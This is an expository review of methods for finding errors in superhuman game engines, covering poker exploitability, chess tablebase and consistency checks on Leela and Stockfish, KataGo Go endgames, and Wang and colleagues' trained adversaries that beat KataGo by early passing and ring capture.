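In some forms of poker, researchers can calculate exploitability exactly. Heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game with fixed bet sizes, has about 10<sup>14</sup> decision points. In 2011, Johanson and colleagues published a faster way to calculate best responses in games this large. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) credits the ability to measure exploitability with much of the later progress. In 2015, a program called Cepheus essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em, using over 900 years of processor time.

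For smaller games, the calculation is quick enough to use as a safety check. Li and Huang built a program that departs from equilibrium play to exploit an opponent's mistakes. Before adopting a new strategy, the program calculates the best response to it and rejects the strategy if the possible loss exceeds a set limit. Its average loss then stays within that limit against every possible opponent, including one who knows its strategy. A win rate can't guarantee this, however many hands are played.

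No-limit hold'em allows bets of any size and has over 10<sup>160</sup> decision points, so exact calculation is infeasible there too. Lisý and Bowling instead wrote a simple attacking program and gave it the strategy of the program it faces. After each action, the attacker updates the probability of each of the 1,326 hands its opponent might hold. It then picks the bet with the highest expected profit, assuming no further betting. This falls well short of a best response, but it is legal play, so the attacker's winnings are a lower bound on exploitability.

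The top three programs in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition were separated by at most 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand, a big blind being the larger of the two compulsory bets. Lisý and Bowling tested the second- and third-placed programs and two older ones. Each lost more than 3,180 thousandths per hand to a worst-case opponent, whereas a player who folds every hand loses 750. The differences between the top three were less than a hundredth of these losses, which the competition results did not reveal. Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition but lost more than Act1 did to the worst-case opponent.

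A failed attack is weak evidence that a program is safe. In another test, Lisý and Bowling examined a program that took full account of the cards but had planned for only a few bet sizes. When they limited the attacker to those sizes, the attacker lost 536 thousandths of a big blind per hand, although a true best response under the same limits would have won 90. When they allowed 56 bet sizes, the attacker won 2,403.

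Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic*, found a similar gap in a card game designed for AI competitions. The reigning champion, ByteRL, plays without search. Rubin built a program that does search, and in one configuration it won 50.5% of its games against ByteRL, so the two seemed about equal. He then trained a separate attacker against each program. The attacker trained against ByteRL won 90.1% of its games, while the one trained against the searching program won only 61.9%.

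The two programs were not quite as equal as their head-to-head results suggest. In those games, Rubin's program had to guess which cards were in its opponent's deck, but in the attack it knew them. With that knowledge, it beat ByteRL in 59.6% of games, a lead of 68 Elo points. The two attack results are about 300 points apart, so the difference in strength explains only a small part of that gap.

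Rubin trained only one attacker per program, so another training run might have produced a better attacker against the program that searches. In a second configuration, which considered 64 possible arrangements of the opponent's cards instead of 16, the attacker won 69.3% of games. With one run per configuration, we can't tell whether the extra sampling made the program easier to exploit or the attacker learned better that time. Rubin's main result came from another version, which won 51.35% of 10,000 games against ByteRL under competition time limits, and he did not train an attacker against it.

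## Solved endgames and consistency checks: errors found without an opponent

When an engine plays against itself, Black wins some games and White wins others. Haque, Husna and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* that this couldn't happen with perfect play. The same colour would win every game or, in chess, every game might be a draw. Even the strongest engines must therefore make mistakes that change results, but the results don't show which moves were mistakes.

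Researchers can find such errors without training an attacker by testing the engine on positions whose correct result is known, or by checking whether its evaluations of related positions contradict each other.

### How tablebases are built

A chess tablebase lists the correct result of every position with a given set of pieces. A program builds it by working backwards from checkmate. For king and queen against king, it lists every legal arrangement of the three pieces, with either side to move, and marks every checkmate as lost for the player to move. It then marks a position as a win if any move leads to a position marked as lost for the opponent, and as a loss if every legal move leads to a position the opponent wins. The program repeats these two steps until a pass adds no new marks. The remaining positions are draws.

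A capture or pawn promotion changes the set of pieces, so the program first needs the tables for the resulting sets. Otherwise, the method is the same as idealised self-play, but a tablebase program actually visits every position.

Tablebases cover very little of chess because each extra piece can stand on up to 64 squares, which multiplies the size of the table. The five-piece endgame of king, queen and rook against king and queen, for example, has over 200 million positions. A game starts with 32 pieces, but in 2024 the tables were complete only up to seven, and work on eight was under way.

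### Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish against tablebases

In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) tested Leela Chess Zero on all the non-trivial endgames with three or four pieces, leaving out positions where every move gives the same result. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, so Leela didn't have to find the quickest win. They tested a strong network, the best available in May 2021, and a weak one from early in training, each with no search and with 400 visits.

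The six four-piece endgames they tested add up to about 20.6 million positions:

| Network | Mistakes with no search | Mistakes with 400 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2,061,880 (10%) | 171,936 (0.8%) |
| Strong | 47,581 (0.23%) | 714 (0.003%) |

The strong network made fewer mistakes with no search than the weak network did with 400 visits. With search, the strong network made a mistake in about one in 29,000 positions, and it made none in the three-piece endgames. More than half of the 714 mistakes came from endgames in which each side has a king and one pawn.

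Haque and colleagues traced how the remaining errors arose. Search usually corrects a bad suggestion from the policy network if the value network is accurate. In one position, the policy network ranked a queen move that only draws slightly above the winning move. The value network scored the position after the winning move at 0.35 and the position after the drawing move at 0.01, where 1 is a certain win and 0 is a draw, so the search switched to the winning move after a few visits.

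The search can select the wrong move when the value network is wrong. In another position, the value network gave 0.91 to a king move that draws and 0.85 to one that wins, and the policy network also ranked the drawing move higher. The search needed about 12,000 visits to switch to the winning move. In a further position, the policy network alone ranked a winning pawn move first, but the search selected a drawing king move up to 1,600 visits and settled on the win only from about 2,700.

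Mistakes were also more common in positions that were probably rarer in Leela's training. Haque and colleagues sorted positions by the number of half-moves (single moves by one player) between the decision and checkmate. Without search, the network made more mistakes at distances that few positions have. Nobody had counted how often such positions came up in Leela's self-play, so this is only suggestive, but one would expect this pattern from a network that learns from examples. With 400 visits of search, mistakes remained only in positions far from checkmate.

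Leela plays endgames with five pieces less accurately than those with four. Haque, Husna and colleagues tested it on a random 1% of positions with king, queen and rook against king and queen, and it made errors much more often in drawn positions than in won ones. More search again reduced the errors considerably. The low error rates with four pieces therefore don't carry over to positions with more pieces, and most of a chess game is played with far more than five.

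*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared the two engines on about 18 million positions with three to five pieces, including 1% samples of the five-piece endgames. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. Stockfish was almost perfect with three pieces and better in most of the five-piece endgames, while Leela was better in most of the four-piece ones. Drawn positions with queen against rook were among the hardest for both engines, with Stockfish making mistakes in 9.6% of them and Leela in 4.6%.

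These figures are weak evidence of how Stockfish plays in practice. Its network evaluates positions and doesn't propose moves, so playing without search removes most of its strength. Sadmine and colleagues also set Stockfish to an Elo rating of 2,850, the highest its strength setting offered but still below its full strength.

They then let both engines search 400 positions per move in four of the endgames. Both improved greatly and Leela stayed ahead, but the equal allowance favoured Leela. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) found that Stockfish has to examine about 81,000 positions per move to play as well as Leela does with 400.

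Sadmine and colleagues looked separately at won positions in which the weaker side has only a king and a pawn. A human would rarely miss the chance to take that pawn when White is attacking it. Yet with king, queen and rook against king and pawn, 87% of Stockfish's mistakes came in positions where the pawn was under attack. The study's counts imply that it erred about five times as often there as when the pawn was safe. Sadmine and colleagues call this a cause for concern, but the error rate was still only about 0.4%, and in most of the other endgames both engines did better when the pawn was under attack.

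Tablebase errors have limited practical importance because engines can look up the answers during a game. They are useful as a sample of the mistakes engines make, taken from positions where every move can be checked. The same kind of check became possible for the board game awari when Romein and Bal solved it completely in 2002. It showed that two leading programs that people had assumed were almost perfect played a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

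### KataGo on Go endgames with exact solutions

Go has no tablebases because the board fills up instead of emptying. Programs can still solve some late positions exactly, because safe stones divide the unsettled parts of the board into separate areas. A move in one area doesn't affect the others, so a program can solve each area separately and then work out the order in which to play them.

Husna and Müller (2025) used such a program in *Analysing KATAGO*. It first identifies safe stones and territory, then calculates how much each move in each remaining area would improve the player's position there. If one move is at least as good as all the others by this measure, it must be correct. If the measure can't rank the best candidates, the program searches only those moves. It can solve problems more than 60 moves long, far longer than a whole-board search could manage.

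The test started from 22 problems that the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe published in 1994. White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, so even the smallest mistake loses the game. Husna and Müller also used versions with the clearer boundaries between areas that their solver needs, and hundreds of easier positions derived from these. The table shows the share of moves that a strong KataGo network got right, averaged over five runs.

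| Problems | Positions | No search | 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Versions with clearer boundaries | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfectly played games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Positions from parts of one large problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The last two sets are easier partly because many of their positions have four to ten winning moves, compared with one or two in the original problems.

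Husna and Müller then doubled the search ten times, up to 102,400 visits. The strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell. In one problem with a single winning move, KataGo's estimate of White's chances stayed below 40%, when it should have been 100%. The policy network had given the winning move a probability of about 10%, and the search eventually put nearly all its visits into a losing move. KataGo didn't find the win even with 200,000 visits, well above the 128 or so that make it superhuman.

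In another problem, KataGo found a winning move with a small search and abandoned it after a longer search. It rated nearly all the plausible moves as likely to win, so it had no good basis for choosing between them. Husna and Müller trace many of the errors to long corridors of empty points whose values differ only slightly. KataGo often chooses a simple capture that is worth a little less.

KataGo also played from 120 of the easier positions against the exact solver. It started each game with a theoretical win and kept it in 109 of them, or 90.8%. This is consistent with its accuracy on single moves. If errors are independent, an engine that is right 98.3% of the time will get six such decisions in a row right in about 90% of games.

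These are errors of a point or so in positions composed to be difficult, and a strong human could easily make them too. They are much smaller than the error that Wang and colleagues exploited, in which KataGo loses a large group of stones. Such an endgame test could not have found that weakness, because the solver works only where the surrounding stones are already safe, and in the positions that KataGo misjudges they may not be.

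### Plaskett's puzzle

Composed chess puzzles provide known answers for positions with more pieces than solved endgames, since anyone can check a solution once it is found. One of the most famous is Plaskett's puzzle, which Gijs van Breukelen composed in 1970. The English grandmaster Jim Plaskett showed it to players at a tournament in Brussels in 1987. Several leading grandmasters failed to solve it before the former world champion Mikhail Tal did.

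White appears to be losing but can force checkmate in 15 moves. The solution is hard to see because White's third move is a bishop check that lets Black capture a knight, and nothing shows that the sacrifice works until the checkmate is nearly complete. The original puzzle let Black avoid checkmate, so *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021) uses a corrected version with one knight moved.

Stockfish 14 found the checkmate in 24 minutes on an ordinary processor, after examining about 1.9 billion positions. Leela had not found it after 60 million. It ranked the correct first move fourth, gave White a 4.9% chance of winning with it, and had spent only 7.4% of its search on it. Based on the two engines' speeds in a tournament final that year, Leela had 34 times as much computing power for the task as Stockfish.

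Maharaj and colleagues then played the first move for both engines. From there, Leela found the checkmate after 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed about 500 million. Leela therefore evaluated the position well enough to solve most of the puzzle with about a hundredth of the search. It failed on the full puzzle because its search gives few visits to a move that both networks rate poorly. Stockfish also neglects unpromising moves at first, but returns to them as it searches deeper.

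This is one puzzle, chosen because it is hard, and both engines have improved since 2021. But it shows that an engine can miss a forced win even after searching many thousands of times longer than it needs to play at a superhuman level.

### The rule behind consistency checks

Most positions in a real game have too many pieces for a tablebase and no published solution. If an engine gives White a 70% chance of winning, no human can tell whether 60% would be more accurate. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, meaning that a tester has no way to look up the right output. They usually address it with metamorphic testing, which compares the outputs for related inputs, as Chan et al. (2025) explain in *Beyond Accuracy*.

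Fluri and colleagues state the idea as a general rule. Suppose *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and so on are questions, and *y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub> and so on are their true answers, which nobody knows. The tester needs a relation *P* between the questions that guarantees a relation *Q* between the true answers:

$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots) \implies Q(y_1, y_2, \dots)$$

If the questions satisfy *P* but the engine's answers violate *Q*, at least one of the answers is wrong. For example, let *P* be "the second position is the first one with the colours swapped" and *Q* be "the player to move has the same chances in both". If an engine answers 70% for one position and 40% for the other, it has made at least one error, and both answers may be wrong.

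Every violation is therefore a real error, provided that the rule linking *P* to *Q* is sound. Chess has several rules that even a beginner can verify, and Fluri and colleagues used four:

- **Forced moves.** If a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change the outcome. The positions before and after it should have the same value.
- **Board transformations.** Pawns move in one direction and castling depends on where the king and rook start. Without pawns or castling, the board can be rotated or reflected without changing anything that matters.
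- **Position mirroring.** Swapping the two sides' pieces, and whose turn it is, should leave the chances of the player to move unchanged. This works in any position.
- **Recommended moves.** An engine's evaluation is supposed to assume best play. If it plays the move it considers best, its evaluation should stay about the same.

The last rule is slightly looser than the others. Some uncertainty disappears with every move, so Fluri and colleagues ignored small changes there.

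### Inconsistencies in Leela Chess Zero

Leela was tested with 400 visits on 400,000 middle-game positions from master games. The board transformations required positions without pawns, which rarely occur in such games, so 200,000 were generated at random with eight pieces each, one more than the completed tablebases cover.

Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss through 0 for a draw to 1 for a certain win. The table shows how often two evaluations differed by more than a given amount when they should have matched.

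| Check | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Rotating or reflecting the board produced a gap of more than 0.5, half the distance from a draw to a certain win, for about 180 of the 200,000 boards. In one position from a master game, Leela recommended a rook move and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the move, its estimate was 0%, because the move let White force checkmate.

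The four rows aren't directly comparable. For the board transformations, Fluri and colleagues compared several versions of each board and kept the largest difference, which gave Leela more chances to fail. Those boards are also unlike the positions in most games. The very low rate for mirroring is probably partly due to Leela's design. AlphaZero-style chess engines present the board to the network from the point of view of the player to move, so swapping the colours hardly changes the input. When an engine passes a check because its design guarantees the result, passing isn't evidence that its evaluations are good.

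More search made Leela more consistent, but slowly. Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move check with 3,200 visits, eight times as many as before, and the number of failures fell by a factor of between 3 and 6.6, depending on the size of the gap. They found that failures plotted against search form close to a straight line when both are on logarithmic scales. If that trend continued, making failures a hundred times rarer would take between 160 and 6,000 times as much search.

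### Searching for the worst inconsistencies

Leela handles most randomly sampled positions well, so Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on evolution. It starts with 1,000 random boards and scores each by how much Leela's evaluation changes when the board is rotated 180 degrees. It keeps the boards with the largest changes, combines pairs of them by exchanging pieces, and makes small random alterations. It repeats this process for up to 20 generations, then starts again with new boards.

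Running against Leela with 1,600 visits, the genetic algorithm examined 50,000 boards, the same number as in a random sample. In the random sample, 0.01% of boards, or about five, had a gap above 0.75. The genetic algorithm's first run raised this to 0.09%. A second run reached 0.2% and found a gap larger than 1, which random sampling had never done.

The genetic algorithm's advantage applies only to large gaps. Gaps above 0.05 appeared in 15% of the random boards and about 9% of the algorithm's. Boards descended from the same parents also tend to look alike, so nine times as many failures doesn't necessarily mean nine times as many different weaknesses. Still, the experiment shows how much a failure rate can depend on how the tester chooses positions. Leela was the same engine in both cases, and the algorithm didn't need access to its internals. The Leela experiments took about nine days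 in total on the eight graphics processors that Fluri and colleagues used, equivalent to 73.5 days on one.

### Stockfish and the effect of search depth

Fluri and colleagues ran the same four checks on two versions of Stockfish 15.1. One evaluated positions with its neural network and the other with the older formula that human experts wrote. The older formula is less accurate, so they let that version search 4.1 million positions per move instead of 81,000. Each version then scored about half the points in matches of at least 1,000 games against Leela with 400 visits.

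| Check | Neural network, gap over 0.5 | Older formula, gap over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Recommended moves | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Position mirroring | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Forced moves | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The two versions were about equally strong by their match results, but the one with the neural network produced 2 to 5.5 times as many large inconsistencies, so strength alone didn't predict consistency. The older version seems to have been more consistent because it searched more positions. When Fluri and colleagues limited it to 81,000 positions as well, its failure rate on board transformations rose from 0.4% to 6.9%.

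All these rates are higher than Leela's, but the comparison is biased against Stockfish. Stockfish reports a 100% chance of winning when it is very confident, whereas Leela does so only when it has found a forced checkmate. This widens the gaps between Stockfish's evaluations. The search limit of 81,000 positions was also tiny for Stockfish, which can search that many in under a millisecond on the fastest hardware.

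*Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) gives a strong reason to doubt that such inconsistencies matter much in Stockfish. An earlier experiment had found many of them, but it searched only ten half-moves ahead, which a club player can manage, and many of its positions were random arrangements, endgames or checkmate problems. Martin and colleagues reproduced its results under the same conditions. When they then used positions from real games, deeper searches and several versions of Stockfish, the evaluations became much more consistent. For every position they studied, the differences disappeared once the search was deep enough.

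Martin and colleagues also traced most of the differences to the order in which Stockfish searches legal moves. Stockfish saves time by searching later moves less deeply and skipping some of them. Rotating the board changes the order, so a search of limited depth covers different lines of play in two equivalent positions. The researchers conclude that this is a feature of the program, not a bug, and that checks of this kind aren't yet an effective way to find faults in Stockfish.

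This is convincing as a statement about the code. Removing the effect would mean giving up shortcuts that make Stockfish strong. But someone who relies on an evaluation at a particular depth can still get a wrong answer. Martin and colleagues show a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games in which Stockfish 15, at a depth of 20 half-moves, gave White a slight edge of 0.66 pawns. With the colours swapped, it gave the corresponding player, now playing Black, a decisive advantage of 2.17 pawns.

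Both studies found that more search reduces inconsistency, but they differ on how much inconsistency remains at the depths people use. For Stockfish, Martin and colleagues have the better evidence because they tested those depths. Their result may not apply to Leela, which searches differently and depends more on its network.

### Errors that these tests miss

An engine that evaluated every position as a draw would pass all four of Fluri and colleagues' consistency checks, but its evaluations would be useless. More realistically, an engine may misjudge a position and all its rotations by the same amount. Rotating the board doesn't change whether a ring of stones can be captured, so if KataGo overrates the ring in every orientation, a symmetry check won't detect the error.

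The recommended-move check would have a better chance, because KataGo's evaluation has to fall at some point before it loses the stones. But the tester would need a position close to that point. In AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol, the evaluation stayed too high for about eight moves, so comparing the evaluation from one move to the next would have shown little until it dropped. A sample of ordinary games would also contain very few suitable positions. Fluri and colleagues warn that passing simple checks doesn't make an engine completely trustworthy.

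Tablebases catch even consistent errors because they supply the true answer. They can also show that an engine makes no mistakes in a given endgame, as they did for Leela with 400 visits in three-piece endgames. No number of successful matches or consistency checks can establish that. The guarantee applies only to those positions and that search setting.

Both kinds of test also find errors that may never lose the engine a game. An engine that wrongly rates its best move at 0.4 instead of 0.9 will still play it if it rates the alternatives lower. In the Carlsen position, Stockfish rated the same side as better both times. An opponent can exploit an error only if it changes the engine's choice of move and occurs in a position that the engine can be led into.

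### Published exploits against chess engines

It is an open question whether anyone can do this to a top chess engine. A brief literature search in October 2026 found only attacks on Go engines, and no published strategy that reliably beats Stockfish or Leela the way Wang and colleagues' adversary beats KataGo. A more thorough search might find one.

Engine errors are likely to be harder to exploit in chess than in Go. An opponent who exploits an error in chess may get only a draw, while the usual komi in Go rules out draws. Stockfish also searches far more positions than KataGo, so it has a better chance of detecting a threat in time. Leela looks like the easier target because its design is close to KataGo's and it can miss a line that its networks rate poorly, as it did in Plaskett's puzzle.

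The nearest precedent is Nakamura's win over Rybka in a locked position in 2008. Rybka was much weaker than today's engines, and one online game doesn't show that the method was reliable. The positions that Fluri and colleagues' genetic algorithm found have eight pieces and no pawns. The experiment did not test whether an opponent could steer a game into them, so it is unclear whether they could be used to attack Leela.

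## Trained adversaries: the search that found KataGo's weaknesses

Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to look for positions that Leela misjudges, which left open whether an opponent could bring those positions about. Wang and colleagues avoided that problem by searching for an opponent instead. They trained a program to win whole games against KataGo, so any error it learned to exploit arose in positions that an opponent could reach.

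The first search produced the pass-adversary, which gets KataGo to end the game too early. After the researchers blocked that attack, a second search produced the cyclic-adversary, which captures rings of stones.

### What the attacker can do

A threat model is a description of what an attacker knows and can do. In this one, the adversary can only place stones and pass, like any Go player, and can't interfere with KataGo's program. KataGo, the victim, stays frozen. It doesn't learn from its losses, so a trick that has worked once will probably work again. The engines people download are normally frozen too.

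The adversary's one advantage over an ordinary player is that it can give KataGo's network any position and see the resulting move probabilities and estimated chance of winning. It can't see the millions of numbers inside the network, but anyone who downloads KataGo can, so a real attacker would have more information than Wang and colleagues gave their adversary.

### Training against a frozen opponent

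The adversary learned from games against KataGo, which had learned from games against itself. It trained only on positions where it was the adversary's turn, because learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo. Its network started from random numbers and was much smaller than KataGo's, which needs about 48 times as much computation to evaluate a position.

The adversary also needed a different tree search. KataGo's search predicts the opponent's replies with KataGo's own policy network, which makes sense in self-play because the opponent is a copy. The adversary's policy network would predict KataGo's moves poorly, so Wang and colleagues changed the adversary's search. When it reaches a position with KataGo to move, it picks a reply at random according to the probabilities from KataGo's policy network.

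Suppose the adversary is considering a trap. KataGo's policy network gives a probability of 0.9 to a reply that ignores the trap, after which the adversary wins, and 0.1 to a reply that defends, after which the adversary loses. An ordinary search with enough visits would find the defence and rate the trap as nearly worthless. In the modified search, nine walks out of ten continue to the winning position. If *V*(*r*) is the adversary's chance of winning after the reply *r*, the estimate for the trap settles near the average

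$$\sum_r P_{\text{victim}}(r) \cdot V(r) = 0.9 \cdot 1 + 0.1 \cdot 0 = 0.9$$

The search therefore favours moves that work against KataGo in particular, even if a beginner could refute them.

These predictions are accurate when KataGo plays without search. When KataGo searches, it sometimes finds a defence that its policy network misses, so the adversary underestimates it. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs KataGo's full search for each prediction. Against KataGo with 4,096 visits, each of the adversary's moves would take about 4,096 times as much compute, so they mostly used the version that doesn't simulate KataGo's search.

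A program that starts by playing at random loses every game to KataGo, so the results give it little to learn from. It can learn something from KataGo's extra training targets, such as predicting who will own each intersection, because these give feedback even in lost games. The main solution was a curriculum of increasingly difficult opponents. The KataGo project publishes its old networks, so the adversary could start against an early one and move on to a stronger one once it was winning often enough.

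The cyclic-adversary's curriculum had 28 stages. The first 11 used successively later KataGo networks without search, and the adversary had to win more than half its games to advance. The remaining stages used the strongest network, increasing its search from 2 visits to 131,072, and required the adversary to win three-quarters of its games.

### The pass-adversary

The pass-adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. Its training took the equivalent of about 20 days on one V100 data-centre graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

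The adversary claims one corner and leaves KataGo the rest of the board. It then places stones in KataGo's area that KataGo could easily capture. KataGo passes without capturing them, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, the adversary gets its whole corner, while much of the empty space in KataGo's area counts for neither player because the adversary's stones are still there. KataGo's exception for permanently safe territory doesn't apply because KataGo hasn't finished securing the area.

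In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last stone in each game, its value network put its chance of winning above 99.5%. The network predicted a win by about 135 points on average, when KataGo was one pass away from losing by about 86.

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) object that people don't score games with dead stones still on the board. They argue that the adversary still loses to KataGo when games are judged realistically. On its website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the team that trained the adversary agrees that KataGo was right in a way, since it could have captured most of those stones and won decisively.

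Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under the rules it was set to play. It had trained under those rules at least as often as under any others, and its network receives the rules as part of its input. KataGo has optional settings that make it pass earlier to suit human opponents, but the team had turned them off.

This shows that passing was a real error under those rules, but the error matters little in practice because the adversary could no longer exploit KataGo once KataGo used 32 visits, far fewer than people normally give it. The weakness was also easy to find. A program that placed stones at random won every game against a KataGo network taken from about a quarter of the way through training, when that network played without search.

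The team's patch prevents KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside permanently safe territory. The pass-adversary then lost every game. The patch hardly affected KataGo's ordinary strength. With 2,048 visits each, the patched version won 461 of 1,000 games against the original, making it about 27 Elo points weaker.

However, the patch created a new weakness. In a standoff called a seki, two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whoever plays there first loses their group. The right move is often to pass, which the patched KataGo can't do. In one such position, the original KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the patched version plays on and loses by 25.5.

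Wang and colleagues discovered this when they trained another adversary, starting from an early KataGo network instead of one with random weights. It consistently set up these standoffs and beat the patched KataGo, but it lost to the original. The weakness a search finds can therefore depend on where it starts, and the search may miss others.

### The cyclic-adversary's results

The cyclic-adversary was trained against the patched KataGo, again starting from random weights. It also beats the unpatched version, so its success doesn't depend on the patch.

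| Victim | Visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched KataGo | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched KataGo | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original KataGo | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original KataGo | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used 600 visits per move in these games. The last row is the least precise because it covers only 50 games, so the 95% interval for the adversary's win rate runs from about 58% to 84%. To finish those games in a reasonable time, the team ran KataGo's search in 1,024 parallel threads, which makes KataGo somewhat weaker than it would be with the same number of visits in a single thread. It is still far stronger than any human at that setting.

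Training the cyclic adversary took 2,223 days of V100 GPU time, or about nine months on eight GPUs. That is 14% of the estimate for KataGo's training, and the true share may be lower because the KataGo figure is a minimum. A version with a little over half that training won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits. The adversary played only about a million training games, compared with KataGo's 57 million, but games against an engine that searches deeply take a lot of compute.

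The adversary took a long time to develop the ring strategy. A Go expert on the team studied games from different stages of training and found no consistent strategy in the earliest ones. About 40% of the way through training, the adversary was luring KataGo into building large groups with few liberties, surrounded by ko fights and stones that KataGo could capture. KataGo failed to detect that its own group was about to run out of liberties. This strategy worked when KataGo played without search but almost never when it used 4,096 visits.

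By the halfway point of training, the adversary was mostly using rings. It still struggled against KataGo with search until around 90% of the way through, when it began setting traps that took more moves to complete. If the curriculum had stopped at opponents without search, the weakness might have looked like one that a little search would fix.

The rings also need a large board. The adversary trained on boards from 7 by 7 to 19 by 19, but it built rings and won only on boards of at least 12 by 12, so tests on smaller boards would have missed the weakness.

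### One cyclic game from the first stones to the capture

Wang and colleagues describe one typical game in detail. KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits and the patch, and the adversary plays White.

White plays poor, unusual moves from the start. Before move 10, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 90%, and a strong human in Black's position would also have a large advantage.

At move 20, White begins to build a small square of four stones in the top left. The square is dead by normal standards. Elsewhere, White stays close to the edges, mostly on the second and third lines, and Black gains control of the centre. The team suspects that this helps White later, because KataGo's position in the centre is so strong that it treats moves there as safe to ignore.

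At move 74, White starts using the supposedly dead stones to surround Black's stones in the top left. Over more than 100 moves, Black's stones there form a closed ring around White's, and White's other stones close in from outside. Black could still save the ring with simple moves and win by a huge margin. Any human who normally played as well as KataGo would find those moves, and someone who had played for only a few months might too.

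KataGo plays elsewhere. White's move 189 makes the capture unavoidable and decides the game. Play continues for another 109 moves, but Black cannot recover.

In games like this, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before White captures the ring. In one game, the estimate swung back and forth during a ko fight before settling on a loss. The adversary's estimates are less confident and change much more slowly.

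The adversary sometimes fails to finish the attack. The expert examined ten of its losses, and in all of them it had built a ring or come within one stone of doing so. In six, KataGo broke out of the encirclement, though often with moves it might have played anyway to finish a winning game. In the other four, the adversary could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn, but it let KataGo save the ring. Some of these mistakes came from the low-compute search, which predicted that KataGo would miss the threat and so didn't prioritize an immediate capture.

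### How much search KataGo needs to see the threat

More search does help KataGo find winning moves. The expert selected ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win against an earlier version of the adversary. KataGo preferred a winning move in five of them with 50,000 visits and in eight with 500,000.

The fully trained adversary partly offsets this by setting deeper traps. Against KataGo with 1,600 visits, the earlier version captured the ring an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. The full version, against 10 million visits, averaged 8.4 moves. Each average comes from 25 games. A trap two moves longer is harder to find because the search has to follow a longer line of moves that KataGo's networks rate poorly.

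The team then took five lost games in which KataGo had used a million visits per move and gave it a billion visits at its last chance to win. It still chose a losing move in all five. The sample is small and comes only from games KataGo had already lost, so we can't use it to estimate how often a billion visits would fail in general. But the result rules out search as a complete solution on any hardware people now use to play Go.

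### What happens at layer 26

Wang and colleagues looked inside KataGo's network to find where the error arises. The network processes a position in about 40 layers. At each layer, it represents the board as 256 channels, each a 19 by 19 grid of numbers called activations.

Researchers compared pairs of almost identical positions, one with a closed ring of stones and the other with the ring opened by moving a stone or changing the colour of one or two. Opening the ring didn't change which groups were alive or what the best moves were, and it changed the score by at most a point. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions in some pairs very differently.

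In the early layers, the activations for both positions were similar. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed strongly across the whole board. The same channels stood out in a position the team built by hand, in one from a human's game against KataGo, and in one adapted from a game against the adversary. As a control, the team changed a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and the difference disappeared. These channels therefore seem to respond to closed rings, although the evidence comes from only a few positions.

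The KataGo project later began training on ring positions, which changed the same channels. This makes it more likely that the channels are involved in the error, but they may not be its source. Across the whole network, the retrained versions began to diverge from the original several layers before layer 26, so that layer may only pass on an earlier mistake.

The activations also don't explain why the network misevaluates rings. David Wu, KataGo's developer, suggested that information about liberties passes from stone to stone around the ring, and that the network doesn't detect when it has returned to the start. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe. This fits KataGo's overconfidence, but a channel that reacts to rings would also fit other explanations. Wang and colleagues suggest these channels as a possible target for intervention.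 Changing their activations and checking whether KataGo then evaluated the ring correctly would test their role more directly.

### Transfer to Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

The team also ran the cyclic adversary, without further training, against two other Go engines. It beat Leela Zero in 8 of 132 games (6.1%) and ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142 (3.5%). Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo 80,000. At these settings, both engines won most of their games against KataGo when it used 128 visits, so they were probably superhuman.

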